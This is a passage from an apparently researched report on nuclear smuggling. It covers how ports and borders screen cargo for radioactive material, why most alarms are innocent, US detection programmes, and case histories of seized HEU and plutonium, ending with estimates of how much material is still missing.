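The offer also faces a legal challenge from an environmental law group in South Carolina, which on September 8, 2026 demanded a public environmental review, according to nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). The department has kept going, and in November it chose eight research projects to share up to $50 million for fuels made from plutonium and similar elements, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026). No company is publicly known to have signed for any of the 19.7 tonnes.

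## Detecting material at borders and in cargo

Stolen material may have to cross a border before anyone can use it, which gives customs officers a chance to find it. Much of their effort goes into shipping containers. Ships carry about 90 percent of world trade, and a busy port such as Rotterdam handles tens of thousands of containers a day.

### A container's path through screening

Screening begins before a container leaves for the United States, when software at Customs and Border Protection scores its risk from the cargo manifest and other trade data. American officers at 61 foreign ports can then ask local customs to inspect high-scoring containers. According to the National Academies, this scheme, the Container Security Initiative, checks the papers of more than 80 percent of US-bound containers.

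Such software looks for patterns in past smuggling, but there have been few nuclear cases to learn from. It also depends on accurate paperwork. When the National Cargo Bureau, a maritime safety organisation, opened 500 containers of a kind that inspectors do not normally open, 55 percent broke safety rules and some held misdeclared dangerous goods. Those goods were ordinary industrial hazards, but a false manifest would also mislead the software about nuclear material.

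At many ports the container then passes a radiation portal monitor, a fixed detector beside the traffic lane that scans it in less than a minute. An alarm sounds if the reading exceeds a set threshold. *Combating nuclear smuggling?*, a 2019 study of port staff, distinguishes three kinds of alarm. A false alarm comes from a fault or a passing change in background radiation. An innocent alarm comes from lawful cargo that gives off some radiation, such as medical isotopes, granite, bananas or cat litter. The third kind comes from radioactive material that has escaped official control.

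An officer first checks whether the declared cargo explains the radiation reading. If it doesn't, the truck leaves the line and someone spends about 20 minutes examining the container with a handheld instrument that identifies the radioactive isotope. The port may also take an X-ray image. If the source is still unclear, specialists unpack the container. By one estimate, unpacking takes five inspectors more than three hours.

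Inspectors need to finish checking a container before it goes aboard a ship. Containers at sea stand in stacks ten or more deep, with gaps of about two feet between them. A boarding party cannot reach a suspicious one, so the ship has to find a port with a crane to move it.

### What the detectors can sense

In 1946 a senator asked Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, how to detect an atomic bomb smuggled into a city. He answered "with a screwdriver", meaning that inspectors would have to open every crate. The government then commissioned a secret study, which became known as the Screwdriver Report. It concluded that detectors would work only at short range and that shielding could make them less effective.

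Both limits still apply to portal monitors because they are passive instruments, measuring only the radiation that the cargo gives off. HEU gives off little, and dense material around it absorbs some of that. Sources for a dirty bomb are usually far more radioactive and easier to detect.

Imaging machines send X-rays or gamma rays through the container and record how much comes out the other side, so dense objects show up as dark areas. Imaging can reveal heavy material that might be hiding a radioactive source, though it does not detect radioactivity. It and radiation detection therefore cover some of each other's weaknesses, and the National Academies want ports to use them together. An image still needs interpretation, because plenty of lawful cargo is dense.

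### Why almost every alarm is innocent

Suppose ten million containers enter a country each year and 1 percent set off an innocent alarm. That makes 100,000 innocent alarms a year, or a million in a decade. Suppose one of the decade's 100 million containers hides weapons-usable material, and the portal monitor has a 50 percent chance of detecting it. The expected number of true alarms in the decade is then one half, or one for every two million innocent alarms.

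An alarm makes a container about fifty times more likely to be the dangerous one, but that only raises the chance from one in 100 million to one in two million. An officer could spend a whole career without seeing a true alarm.

Each row below changes one thing in this example.

| Change | Innocent alarms left | True alarms expected | Innocent alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 2,000,000 |
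| The monitor detects every real shipment | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Only 0.1 percent of containers set off innocent alarms | 100,000 | 0.5 | 200,000 |
| A second check clears 99 percent of innocent alarms and, by mistake, 10 percent of true ones | 10,000 | 0.45 | About 22,000 |
| A correct tip-off narrows the search to 1,000 containers | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |

A perfect monitor would double the chance of catching the shipment, but an alarm would be hardly more likely to mean smuggled material. A good second check raises that likelihood much more and only slightly reduces the chance of catching the shipment. The tip-off makes the largest difference, even though the monitor is no better than before. Officers could also open all 1,000 containers instead of relying on the monitor. If each container took five people three hours, the search would take 15,000 working hours, which a government with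 a credible warning would surely accept.

Without a tip-off, officers cannot open everything that sets off an alarm. Unpacking 100,000 containers a year would take 1.5 million hours, or more than 800 full-time inspectors. Checking them all with a handheld instrument would take only about 33,000 hours, the work of some 20 officers. This second check is therefore practical, at least in a country that can spread the work across its ports. Keeping staff attentive may be harder when every alarm turns out to be harmless cargo such as tiles or cat litter.

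### How port staff handle alarms

*Combating nuclear smuggling?* compares radiation detection at ports around the world, using interviews and an anonymous survey of people who plan, run or regulate it. About half of the respondents said that more than 80 percent of imported cargo was checked for radiation, while roughly a third put the figure below 20 percent.

Alarm rates varied just as much. An earlier American study found an average rate of just over 1.5 percent at seaports, so the 1 percent in the example is realistic. But about a third of the survey's respondents reported innocent alarms from more than 10 percent of containers, and just under 15 percent reported them from less than 1 percent. Different cargoes explain some of this. Ports also choose different thresholds, and nearly half of the respondents said they set theirs mainly to meet a target alarm rate. Only a third said they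 based the threshold on the radiation from the material they were looking for.

Ports raise the alarm thresholds on their radiation monitors because this immediately eliminates thousands of nuisance alarms and keeps cargo moving. The practice is worrying because it also makes the monitors less likely to detect a real shipment of nuclear material. Such a shipment may not come for decades, and if a monitor misses it, nobody at the port will know.

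Many ports also seem to skip the secondary inspection for most alarms. Just under a fifth of respondents said staff followed up fewer than 1 percent of alarms with one, and nearly a quarter put the share between 1 and 10 percent. At these ports, officers apparently settle most alarms by comparing the reading with the manifest. Some ports lacked working handheld instruments, and for a few the biggest problem was getting permission or staff to hold a container. Nobody can verify these self-reported answers, but port officials had little reason to make their own practice look worse than it was.

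### What the United States built

Detection abroad expanded quickly after September 11, 2001. The United States spent about $86 million on countering nuclear smuggling in other countries between 1992 and 2001, and Congress provided more than $700 million over the next four years. The Energy Department's Second Line of Defense programme, which had begun at Russian border crossings, spread to other countries. In 2003 the department added the Megaports Initiative, which equipped foreign seaports to scan containers. Megaports had a budget of $850 million through 2011, and the department spent a further $1 billion in 59 partner countries by 2015.

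The host countries ran the equipment, and American support at each port lasted three years. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that some ports made little use of their secondary instruments and that some local authorities had never fully supported the programme. It also criticised the plans for keeping the systems running after American support ended.

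In the United States, the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office tried to reduce innocent alarms with a new machine, the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal. It was meant to identify the isotope as the truck drove through, which could have made the handheld check unnecessary. The idea was sound, since fewer innocent alarms would make each remaining one more credible. But the machines did poorly in field tests, and the Department of Homeland Security cancelled the programme in 2011.

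A later attempt to replace ageing portal monitors ran into the same difficulty. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports that the new models were meant to reduce nuisance alarms, but those in testing produced more than the old ones and were over three years late. The department has since dropped the second phase of the purchase, though it is still buying monitors under the first. Defense Daily's *DHS Finds that Legacy RPMs, with Proper Maintenance, Can Last Until 2030* describes a plan to replace about 300 of the monitors at land borders. With good maintenance, most of the others should last until at least 2030.

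### The American programmes in 2026

The first Trump administration merged the office that ran the domestic programme into a new Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. During the merger, Homeland Security cancelled dozens of exercises and lost many of its scientists and policy specialists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (2019). Congress broke up the new office in the spending act of April 2026. Homeland Security normally needs permission from Congress for such a reorganisation, and *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (Painter, 2026) identifies the clause that gave it.

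The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where each part of the work went. Customs and Border Protection received the portal monitors, with $36 million to buy large detection systems and $4 million to support them. Planning of the overall detection system moved to the secretary's office, research to the science directorate, and help for cities to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. One benefit is that the officers who use the monitors now also buy them, since GAO's main complaint in 2022 was that the purchases might not suit those officers. But the department no longer has an office dedicated to the whole task.

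The programme abroad, now called Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence, received $181 million in 2026, and the administration has asked for $136 million for 2027. The Department of Energy says in *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, its budget request to Congress, that the programme now favours equipment for police and patrols away from official crossings, where most seizures happen. Equipping these teams typically costs a fifth as much as installing portal monitors. The department also wants partner countries to take over the running costs sooner, although GAO's findings in 2012 suggest that some may not keep the equipment running.

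Spending on imaging has grown, mainly to catch drugs at land borders. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has received more than $2 billion for imaging since 2019. The share of commercial vehicles scanned at land crossings rose from 16 percent in 2020 to 27 percent in 2024, a GAO official told a House hearing covered in Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). GAO's *Border Security* (2026) reports that only 52 of 153 planned large machines were fully working in February 2025. CBP requires its officers to inspect every "high risk" commercial vehicle but has never clearly defined the term, so nobody can tell whether officers meet the requirement.

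Some of the delay arose because the imaging machines can interfere with another layer of detection, the nearby portal monitors. *CBP dinged on port of entry inspections in OIG report*, a summary of an inspector general's findings by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives this interference as one reason many of the machines went uninstalled. Homeland Security planned to begin testing a remedy at a large border crossing by the end of 2026. If it works, Customs and Border Protection expects to start installing it in 2028, according to GAO.

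### A model of the whole chain

In *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006) built a mathematical model to work out which containers a government should test, how, and at which port to get the best screening from a given budget. The model has 11 layers of security. Three come before the container reaches the foreign port: a scheme that certifies trusted shippers, the seal on the container, and the targeting software. The other eight come from four tests (neutron detection, gamma-ray detection, imaging and opening the container), each of which can take place at both the foreign and the American port.

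The model is a game in which the government first chooses a testing strategy, and the terrorists, who know the strategy, then choose the approach most likely to defeat it. The government therefore wants the strategy with the best worst case. A strategy that catches 40 percent of each of two kinds of attempt is better than one that catches 80 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other, because the terrorists would choose the kind caught least often. Costs and queues at the ports limit which strategies the government can choose.

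Wein and colleagues assumed that each of the first three layers would stop or flag at most one attempt in five. They say they chose these figures "somewhat arbitrarily" but tried to err on the high side. They also assumed that the software would clear 97 percent of harmless containers as trusted. At the time, the United States was testing only the containers that the software flagged. Detection therefore depended almost entirely on the three weakest layers, and the chance of it was low.

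Their main recommendation was to test trusted containers as well, using both radiation detectors and imaging, and to open any container that the imaging could not penetrate. They estimated that a high chance of detecting a plutonium weapon with existing equipment would cost several billion dollars a year if the testing took place in American ports, and about five times as much if it took place overseas. If "several" means three, testing in American ports would cost $300 for each of ten million containers. They thought that more powerful X-ray machines, longer neutron tests, sensors inside containers and better seals might reduce the cost. Even then, detecting shielded HEU would require a method that did not yet exist in practical form.

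American ports have since begun screening far more containers with portal monitors, so part of the criticism is out of date. The recommendation on imaging is still largely unmet. In 2024 the National Academies reported that well under 1 percent of US-bound containers went through imaging or similar inspection at the foreign port, and that officers inspected about 3 percent on arrival. The 3 percent figure comes from a freight company's 2019 web page, so it is only a rough guide.

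The model also covers only containers. If a government spent billions on screening them, smugglers might bring material in another way, and the National Academies note that American detection efforts are almost entirely at official entry points. A high detection rate in the model is therefore an upper limit on how much the same spending would reduce the overall risk.

### The law requiring every container to be scanned

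In 2007 Congress chose the more expensive option of scanning cargo abroad. A container may enter the United States by sea only if a foreign port has scanned it with both imaging and radiation detectors before loading. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* sets a deadline of July 1, 2012, but lets the secretary of homeland security extend it by two years at a time after certifying that at least two of six conditions hold. The six include a lack of suitable equipment, too many false alarms, ports with no room for the machines, and significant harm to trade.

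Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, granted the first extension shortly before the deadline. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* quotes her two reasons, damage to trade and a lack of space at foreign ports. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again and called compliance "highly improbable", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*. The extensions were continuing when the National Academies reported in 2024. The European Union also opposed the law, arguing that it would raise costs and disrupt trade for little gain in security.

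The National Academies nevertheless favour scanning every container. They think terminal companies could do it as trucks enter the port, and that software could clear any container with no radiation or suspiciously dense contents. Eight companies handle more than half of the world's containers, so a few agreements could cover much of the traffic. The National Academies cite a study of more than 900,000 container movements at two large ports, which found that scanning every container on arrival would cost about $15 per container, while inspecting only a selected few would cost $110 for each one inspected, because workers have to retrieve them from the stacks.

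Scanning every container costs less per inspection than inspecting five in every 100, but almost three times as much in total ($1,500 per 100 containers, compared with $550). Scanning ten million containers would cost $150 million a year, about a hundredth of what Wein's model implies for overseas testing. However, the lower figure covers a quick scan, while the model's figure covers testing with a high chance of catching a weapon, including the work of opening containers.

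The law's main weakness is that it requires a scan but does not require anyone to open a container that looks suspicious. At an alarm rate of 1 percent, full compliance would give foreign port staff 100,000 alarms a year to resolve for the United States, and the 2019 survey suggests that many would resolve them by consulting the manifest. Enforcing the law as written would probably increase scanning more than it improved security. A smaller requirement, with common thresholds and a second check for every unexplained alarm, looks like better value.

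A stronger argument for universal scanning is that it could help trade resume after an attack. If a bomb arrived in a container, the public would distrust every other container, and politicians would probably demand immediate inspection of them all. The National Academies expect that this would stop trade and leave ships queuing as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. With scans of every container already on file, officials might trace the breach and let the rest of the cargo move.

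### The case for detectors

Supporters of detection can argue that it could deter terrorists even if it would miss most shipments. A drug trafficker who sends a hundred loads can lose some and still profit, but a terrorist group that has spent years obtaining one bomb's worth of material may be unable to replace it. Even a 30 percent chance of losing the material and being arrested could lead that group to give up or choose another kind of attack. *Combating nuclear smuggling?* calls this deterrence by denial. The argument is plausible, but nobody can count the plots that detectors have deterred. Deterrence also works best if smugglers overestimate the detectors, and official reports on the detectors' limits are public.

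Detectors find lost radioactive material. Survey respondents traced alarms to contaminated goods, mislabelled sources and "orphan" sources with no owner. Scrap dealers have repeatedly sent discarded cobalt-60 sources to be melted down, and hundreds of shipments of contaminated metal have turned up around the world. Catching these sources and shipments protects workers and customers and keeps material that could be used in a dirty bomb off the market. The Energy Department credits its foreign partners with intercepting dozens of radioactive sources and hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material, a broad term that includes natural uranium.

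This record is good evidence that the equipment works and that some staff use it properly, but much weaker evidence that the same ports would detect HEU, which gives off far less radiation than cobalt-60. A fifth of the survey's respondents said their systems were used mainly to detect sources strong enough to endanger health. A few respondents did report alarms from special nuclear material, which includes HEU, but the study could not obtain details.

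Detectors may also make a plot more complicated. A smuggler avoiding official crossings needs guides, vehicles and perhaps the help of a criminal gang, and each extra person might talk to the police. The National Academies expect smugglers to move away from official crossings as checks on lawful trade improve. They therefore recommend that police and border patrols working between the crossings receive regular training in nuclear detection and the equipment to do it.

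## Which layer caught the material that was seized

Radiation detectors have found many lost medical and industrial sources, but police have found most of the stolen weapons-usable material. They usually caught the thieves while they were looking for a buyer, often through luck or a tip-off. This record shows how known thefts were discovered, but it is weaker evidence of how well each layer works, because it leaves out thefts that all the layers missed.

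### Twenty cases from 1992 to 2001

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002) lists 20 smuggling cases since 1992 that involved HEU or plutonium, and how the authorities found the material in each.

| How the authorities found it | Cases | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Police investigation | 17 | 15.8 kg |
| Possibly border detectors and police together | 1 | 0.9 kg |
| Customs search | 1 | 4 g |
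| Contamination test | 1 | Less than 1 mg |

The customs search took place in May 1999 at Rousse, on Bulgaria's border with Romania. An officer suspected a Turkish driver of smuggling and found a document describing uranium among the driver's papers. When the driver offered a bribe, the officer searched the car thoroughly and found a vial of HEU. Border monitors and police may both have contributed to the April 2000 seizure in Batumi, a Georgian port near Turkey, where police arrested four people with 0.9 kilograms of HEU. One report said that the monitors might have detected the material as it arrived from Russia, and that police then followed the smugglers.

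The score of 17 to one is a poor test of border detectors for two reasons. First, 13 of the 20 cases date from 1992 to mid-1995, when few borders had any detectors. Even at the end of 2001, the US Energy Department had equipped only eight Russian crossings. Second, about three-quarters of the material by weight never left Russia, so no border detector could have caught it. Police investigations caught the material in four of the seven cases from 1999 onwards.

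"Police investigation" is also a broad label. Near Murmansk in July 1993, two Russian sailors stole naval reactor fuel containing 1.8 kilograms of HEU. Security officers discovered the theft and caught the men before they left the area, so much of the credit belongs to security at the source. In Lithuania in May 1993, the authorities were investigating a smuggled load of beryllium, an industrial metal, when they discovered that some of it was contaminated with HEU, and there was no evidence that the smugglers knew. At Tengen in Germany, police found six grams of plutonium in the home of a man who also had a conviction for counterfeiting. In Prague, an anonymous tip led police to 2.7 kilograms of HEU, which the smugglers had hidden for about six months while they tried to sell it.

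### Podolsk, 1992: an arrest by chance

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, weighed and issued HEU at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Potter and Sokova (2002) call his theft the first significant case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union. Inflation had made his salary almost worthless, and he had read a newspaper article about thieves who took 1,200 grams of uranium. Between May and September 1992 he took home small amounts of HEU until he thought he had about 1,200 grams. He kept it in a jar on his balcony, and investigators later measured 1,538 grams.

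Camp explains in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that the institute did not notice Smirnov's theft because it accepted processing losses of up to 3 percent, and he took only about 1 percent. The institute also let him work alone with the material and had no radiation monitors at the exits. Camp thinks a two-person rule, a stronger security culture and better physical security would probably have exposed or prevented the theft.

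Smirnov had no buyer. In Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview for American television, he said he had hoped to make at most $500, about two years' pay, to replace his refrigerator and stove. In October he set out for Moscow with the uranium, planning to leave it in a station locker while he looked for customers. At Podolsk station he ran into some neighbours who had stolen batteries from the factory where they worked. Police arrived to arrest the neighbours, took Smirnov too, and learned about the uranium in his bag when he told them.

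In GAO's slightly different version, the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. They were not looking for uranium in either version. A court gave him three years' probation. The case counts as one of the 17 police successes, but the authorities might never have learned of the theft if he had caught an earlier train.

### Munich, 1994: a sting and the dispute over it

On August 10, 1994, police at Munich airport arrested a Colombian and two Spaniards who had just arrived on a Lufthansa flight from Moscow. Their luggage contained 363.4 grams of weapons-usable plutonium, according to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The plutonium was part of 560 grams of mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. Frontline's *Munich* says the supposed buyer was an undercover agent who had played the same role in a smaller case involving highly enriched uranium at nearby Landshut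 that June.

The following April, a press report claimed that the arrest had been a setup. The Los Angeles Times' *German Spy Chief Under Fire Over Alleged Plutonium Sting* (1995) reported that the Bundestag wanted to know whether the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had told its agents to pose as rich foreign buyers. Offers from such buyers would have encouraged the smuggling that Germany was trying to stop. The magazine Der Spiegel described bugged meetings with the sellers in Madrid and Moscow.

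The Bundestag opened an inquiry. The heads of the intelligence service, the BND, denied that it had instigated the smuggling, but some of the evidence was contradictory, RFE/RL reported. The trial judge suggested that the smugglers might get lighter sentences if the BND had started the affair, according to The Independent. In July 1995 the court sentenced the three men to between three and five years in prison. FECL's *Three Men Sentenced in Munich Plutonium Trial* (1995) notes that prosecutors did not charge the undercover agents. According to the Bundestag's inquiry report, a Munich court later penalised an informant and a BND employee for false testimony connected with the trial. Prosecutors in Augsburg concluded that none of the officials and informants they had investigated had committed an offence, the German weekly Jungle World reported.

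Russia said the plutonium was not Russian, but by February 1996 its authorities had arrested several accomplices, including a key figure in the theft, which made the denial harder to believe. GAO names Russia's Institute of Physics and Power Engineering as the likely source. The theft therefore seems to have been real, regardless of who prompted the sale.

It is less clear whether anyone would have stolen the plutonium without the prospect of a German buyer. If the thieves already had it, the sting took dangerous material off the market. If the offer prompted the theft, German agents helped cause the crime they then solved. Either way, the sting brought plutonium to Munich on a passenger flight.

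Statewatch's *Nuclear ploy?* reports that some European officials thought German stings were creating sellers, and complained that undercover buyers had produced an "artificial demand". It also cites figures from the interior minister of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate. People there offered supposed nuclear material for sale in 20 cases between 1992 and mid-1994, but only two cases led to the seizure of anything radioactive, all of it natural uranium. A market made up mostly of frauds fits the complaint, although the fraudsters might also have been responding to newspaper stories about rich buyers.

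Germany gave up such stings after Munich. *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region* (Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, 2014) links this decision to a fall in recorded trafficking. Its database, which combines official and press reports from around the world, shows about half as many incidents in 1996 and 1997 as before. The number of seizures can't show whether fewer people tried to sell once the undercover buyers had gone, or whether as many tried and nobody caught them. Security at Russian sites was also improving, which would have reduced thefts anyway.

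### Georgia, 2003 to 2010

After 2001, HEU seizures shifted to the Black Sea region. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler list three in Georgia, in 2003, 2006 and 2010, and one in Moldova in 2011.

The 2003 case is the best evidence that a border detector can catch HEU. Garik Dadayan, an Armenian, was carrying about 170 grams of it when he set off an American-supplied detector at the border between Armenia and Georgia. But Zaitseva and Steinhäusler could not establish whether the guards had advance intelligence about him. The Taipei Times (2010) reports that Dadayan later told an acquaintance he had been "betrayed", which suggests he suspected a tip-off.

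In *100 Grams (and Counting…)* (2008), the journalist Michael Bronner traces the 2006 case to January 2005, when criminal informants told Georgian intelligence that a Russian called Oleg was looking for a buyer for radioactive material. This was Oleg Khintsagov, a small-time trader. The Georgians asked for a sample, but he did not provide one for almost a year. An undercover officer posing as a Turkish middleman then obtained 2.5 grams. A Georgian laboratory first measured the uranium at 37 percent enrichment, but it was close to 90 percent. The sellers wanted $1 million for 100 grams and said they could supply another two or three kilograms.

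The sellers wanted to meet in South Ossetia, a breakaway region where Georgian police had no authority, but the officer proposed a market in Tbilisi, the capital. On January 31, 2006, Khintsagov and three Georgian partners crossed from Russia with the HEU. The crossing had radiation detectors on both sides, but the men got through.

The sting nearly failed the next day. The police had brought no money, and the sellers refused to hand over the uranium without it. At a second meeting, Khintsagov and the uranium were missing, and the other sellers soon got scared and left. Officers searched the market twice without finding him. They were listening to the group's telephone calls, and that evening they arrested two of the partners outside the Georgian parliament, where one worked as a guard. They eventually arrested Khintsagov in Tbilisi. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler put the HEU seized at 79.5 grams.

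In a preface to Bronner's account, Bunn credits the success to "old-fashioned police work", including tips from criminals, and argues for more international cooperation on stings. The case supports his argument better than Munich does, because Khintsagov had been looking for a buyer for a year before the police obtained a sample, so the sting recovered material that somebody already had. The sting also determined where the HEU would go. The border detectors failed to stop it, but it might never have crossed that border if the officer had not insisted on Tbilisi.

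Nobody has accounted for the two or three kilograms that the sellers promised. They may have been bluffing, since smugglers often exaggerate. No later seizure on Zaitseva and Steinhäusler's list comes close to that amount.

Dadayan left prison after about two years. In 2010 Georgian authorities seized 18 grams of HEU in Tbilisi from two Armenians, and found that Dadayan had supplied it. The uranium was 89 percent enriched, the same as in 2003 and 2006. The 2003 seizure had therefore intercepted one load without cutting off the supply. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler see a second chain linking Rousse in 1999, Paris in 2001 and the Moldovan capital, Chisinau, in 2011, though the link to Chisinau is more tentative. They think the HEU in both chains probably left Russian sites in the 1990s. If so, better guarding since then could not have prevented these cases.

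Broader figures for the region show the same pattern as GAO's table. Police and intelligence services intercepted 118 of the 130 cases between 1991 and 2012 in which people tried to profit from nuclear or other radioactive material, and border services intercepted the other 12. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler explain that smugglers are most vulnerable when looking for a buyer, because the buyer may be an undercover officer.

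### Recent arrests

The most prominent recent prosecution also began with an undercover buyer. Takeshi Ebisawa pleaded guilty in New York in January 2025 to conspiring to traffic nuclear material from Myanmar. American prosecutors described him as a leader of the yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups. He believed the material would go to Iran for a weapons programme, but his contact was an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration. An American laboratory found uranium, thorium and plutonium in the samples. The plutonium was weapons-grade, but prosecutors described only "detectable quantities" of it. The case confirms that Ebisawa had access to some nuclear material, but not to enough for a weapon.

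Georgia made further arrests in July 2025, October 2025 and February 2026. In the October case, the country's security service said three Chinese citizens had tried to buy two kilograms of uranium for $400,000. Such a case is relevant to nuclear explosives only if a laboratory finds that the uranium is highly enriched.

### The IAEA's database

The largest official record is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 countries report voluntarily. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. The agency sorts them by intent, and Nuclear Engineering International gives the totals.

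| Intent | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| Unlikely to involve trafficking or malicious use | 3,147 | 68% |

Most of these incidents have nothing to do with nuclear explosives. Only about 14 percent involved any nuclear material, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). In a typical case from the largest group, someone threw away a radioactive source with scrap metal. Even the 359 include frauds in which the seller had no radioactive material.

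According to the IAEA's fact sheet for 2018, its database then held 285 incidents of confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2019). Of these, 12 involved HEU and two involved plutonium, so only about one in 20 involved weapons-usable material. Another 18 incidents involved HEU but showed no sign of trafficking, and some of this HEU had reached scrapyards in shipments of contaminated metal. Detectors may well have found part of it, because the agency links an earlier rise in such reports to new monitors at borders and scrapyards. Lists of smuggling cases leave these finds out, so they understate what detectors have caught.

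The database also records 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55 percent, or about 400, happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share has been nearly 70 percent. In more than 59 percent of the transport cases, the material is still missing. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) explains that most stolen or missing items are sources used in industry, medicine or materials analysis. Thieves may want the devices for resale or scrap. The figures are a good reason to protect shipments of material that someone could use in a dirty bomb, but they are weak evidence about the risk to HEU, which is rarely among the stolen items.

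Yearly totals are a poor guide to trends. Countries reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the agency attributes the increase to late reports of older cases. Only 34 of the 145 countries reported anything.

Seizures of large amounts seem to have stopped. Physics Today gives 1994 as the last year when anyone seized kilograms of potentially weapons-usable material. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler list two later cases, 1.7 kilograms in Moscow in 1995 and 3.7 kilograms at Elektrostal, near Moscow, in 2000, though Russia never confirmed the second to the agency. Even by their count, no publicly known seizure of that size has occurred for about 25 years. Better security at Russian sites is one plausible reason. Another is that any thieves who still hold large amounts have learned to avoid undercover buyers.

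### What the seizures leave out

Comparing the layers fairly would require knowing how many smugglers each had a chance to catch. Suppose 40 thieves steal material, and police catch 16 before they reach a border. Of the other 24, only five pass working detectors, which catch two. The record would show 16 successes for police and two for detectors, although each caught 40 percent of the thieves it had a chance to catch. The real record may be distorted in this way, since much of the seized material never reached a border.

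The record is also incomplete. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler's database lists 21 thefts of nuclear material in Russia from 1992 to 1995, but a senior official at Russia's atomic energy ministry said in 1999 that the ministry's own sites had recorded 52 diversions in the same period. If that count is right, the public learned of fewer than half of the thefts that officials knew about, and neither figure includes thefts that nobody noticed. GAO also complained in 2002 that countries with American detectors at their borders did not systematically report what the equipment found.

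Most known smugglers were amateurs, which may partly reflect how police catch them. Someone who steals first and looks for a buyer later has to talk to strangers, one of whom may be a police officer. A thief who steals to order for a trusted buyer avoids that risk. The IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded.

Whether organised crime was involved depends on how it is defined. GAO's officials saw no sign of it in the 20 cases up to 2001. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler use a United Nations definition under which three people working together can count as an organised group, and they find three or more offenders in 82 of about 330 incidents around the Black Sea outside Russia. Most of these groups were trying to sell material they already had rather than filling a buyer's order. This weakens the case for a large hidden market, but the evidence comes from the same biased sample of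 people who got caught.

Thefts that never happened leave no record, and neither do the plots that border detectors may have deterred. Smirnov told Frontline that if someone had voiced suspicion, he would have understood that he could not continue. A watchful colleague could therefore have stopped his theft early, and no database would have recorded a success. Police stings may also deter crimes by making sellers distrust every buyer. A count of seizures leaves out the crimes these measures prevented, so it probably undervalues guards and detectors the most.

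### How much is still missing?

Stanev and Fetter estimated that 90 to 250 kilograms of material remains unrecovered. They combined several methods, each starting from the 21 known seizures, which total about 20 kilograms.

The simplest method assumes that police could have recovered any share of the missing material, from none to all, with equal probability. The chance that less than X kilograms is still missing is then:

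**X ÷ (X + 20)**

Besides the even chance of less than 20 kilograms, this gives a 75 percent chance that less than 60 is missing. For a 90 percent chance, the limit is 180 kilograms. (Stanev and Fetter print 120, which does not fit their formula.)

A second method uses recovery rates from other illegal trades. The cited studies estimate that authorities seize 6 to 16 percent of heroin in the United States, 24 to 43 percent of cocaine and 4 to 19 percent of poached African ivory, and that police recover 6 to 20 percent of stolen art. If nuclear material is similar, the median estimate of the missing amount is between 65 and 95 kilograms. The comparison is doubtful. Drug traffickers have regular customers and experienced couriers, while Smirnov had neither, which suggests a higher recovery rate for nuclear material. But police have far more practice at finding drugs, which suggests a lower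 one.

The third method uses the variation in seizures from year to year. Suppose smugglers make the same number of attempts every year, and each attempt has the same chance of ending in a seizure. The share of attempts that police catch is then:

**1 − (variance of yearly seizures ÷ average yearly seizures)**

There are too few cases of weapons-usable material for this method, so Stanev and Fetter used seizures of all radioactive material around the Black Sea. The average was 6.0 a year and the variance 8.1, which gives an impossible share below zero, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Leaving out 1994, an exceptional year, raises the share to about a quarter. A statistical correction that keeps 1994 gives about 15 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the model treats 1994, which was also the year of the Munich sting.

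A fourth method comes from biology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Stanev and Fetter treated two seizures from the same source as a marked fish caught again. Assuming one such repeat among the 21 seizures, they estimated that about 105 lots of material had been in circulation, with a standard deviation of about 70. More repeats would lower the estimate, and Zaitseva and Steinhäusler's two chains of linked cases suggest that there was more than one, so 105 may be too high.

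Together, the methods give 40 to 110 kilograms, with a best estimate of about 80. The average seizure was 0.95 kilograms, but Stanev and Fetter raised the average lot to 2.13 kilograms because thieves may also hold larger lots that police have never found. This adjustment produces the published range and increases the best estimate to 180 kilograms, so more than half of the final figure comes from an assumption about undiscovered lots.

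In a disputed 1998 case, Russian security services reported that workers at a nuclear site in the Chelyabinsk region had tried to divert 18.5 kilograms of HEU. Stanev and Fetter left the case out of their main calculation because nobody had definitively confirmed it. Including it would almost double the total seized and raise the estimate again, to between 100 and 430 kilograms, with a best estimate of 230.

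Stanev and Fetter call their work a preliminary attempt and some of their assumptions "highly questionable." Their estimate is a reasonable warning that enough material for several bombs could be missing, but it is too uncertain to show whether the amount is growing or shrinking, and it cannot show who has the material. Some may be in a forgotten jar like Smirnov's, where neither terrorists nor the police know to look.

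## Finding the gaps between institutions

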